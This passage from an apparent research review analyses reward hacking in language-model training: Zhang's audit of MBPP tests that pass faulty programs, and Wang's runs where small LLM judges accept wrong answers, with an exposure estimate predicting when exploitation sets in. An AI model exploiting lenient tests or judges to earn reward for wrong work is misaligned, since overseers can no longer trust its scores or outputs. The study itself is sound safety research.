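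Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied such errors in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks whose tests sometimes pass faulty programs. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the starting model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. This small audit predicted well which tasks would have rewarded errors, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across tasks. But the share of these errors did not grow over 400 training steps. Training with the original tests instead of the larger set lowered scores on held-out tasks by 0.20 percentage points, and Zhang could rule out a loss of more than 0.75 points. Zhang concludes that the audit shows where errors can be rewarded, but not how much they will harm the trained model. In the largest group of errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no common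 trick for training to reinforce.

Wang's fluent wrong solutions lie in between. They have no string for a detector to count, so nobody can list them before training and calculate an exposure for each. His published figures allow a crude calculation that treats all accepted wrong answers as one exploit. With the smaller policy, 77% of early samples were wrong, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16.1% of wrong answers. At 64 samples per step, that makes 7.9 accepted errors per step, and onset came at about step 49. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, there were 22.4 accepted errors per step, and onset came at step 14.

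Multiplying this rate by the onset step gives between 224 and 420 in eleven of his twelve pairings. The exception is the larger policy with the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, at 605. Across the pairings, the rate has a rank correlation of −0.62 with onset, compared with −0.43 for the initial FPR alone, so including the policy's error rate seems to help here too.

The resemblance to Lyu and colleagues' 281 is probably partly luck, because Wang used a quarter of the batch size, three times the learning rate, a graded reward and a different definition of onset. The pairings also share judges and policies, and the calculation came after the results were known. Training made a rare string common in Lyu and colleagues' runs, but wrong answers already made up at least half of Wang's samples, and training mainly made them more acceptable to the judge. Calculating exposure properly would require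 sorting these wrong answers into kinds before training, such as mistakes in the last sum or misread questions, and measuring how often the policy produces each kind and how often the judge accepts it.
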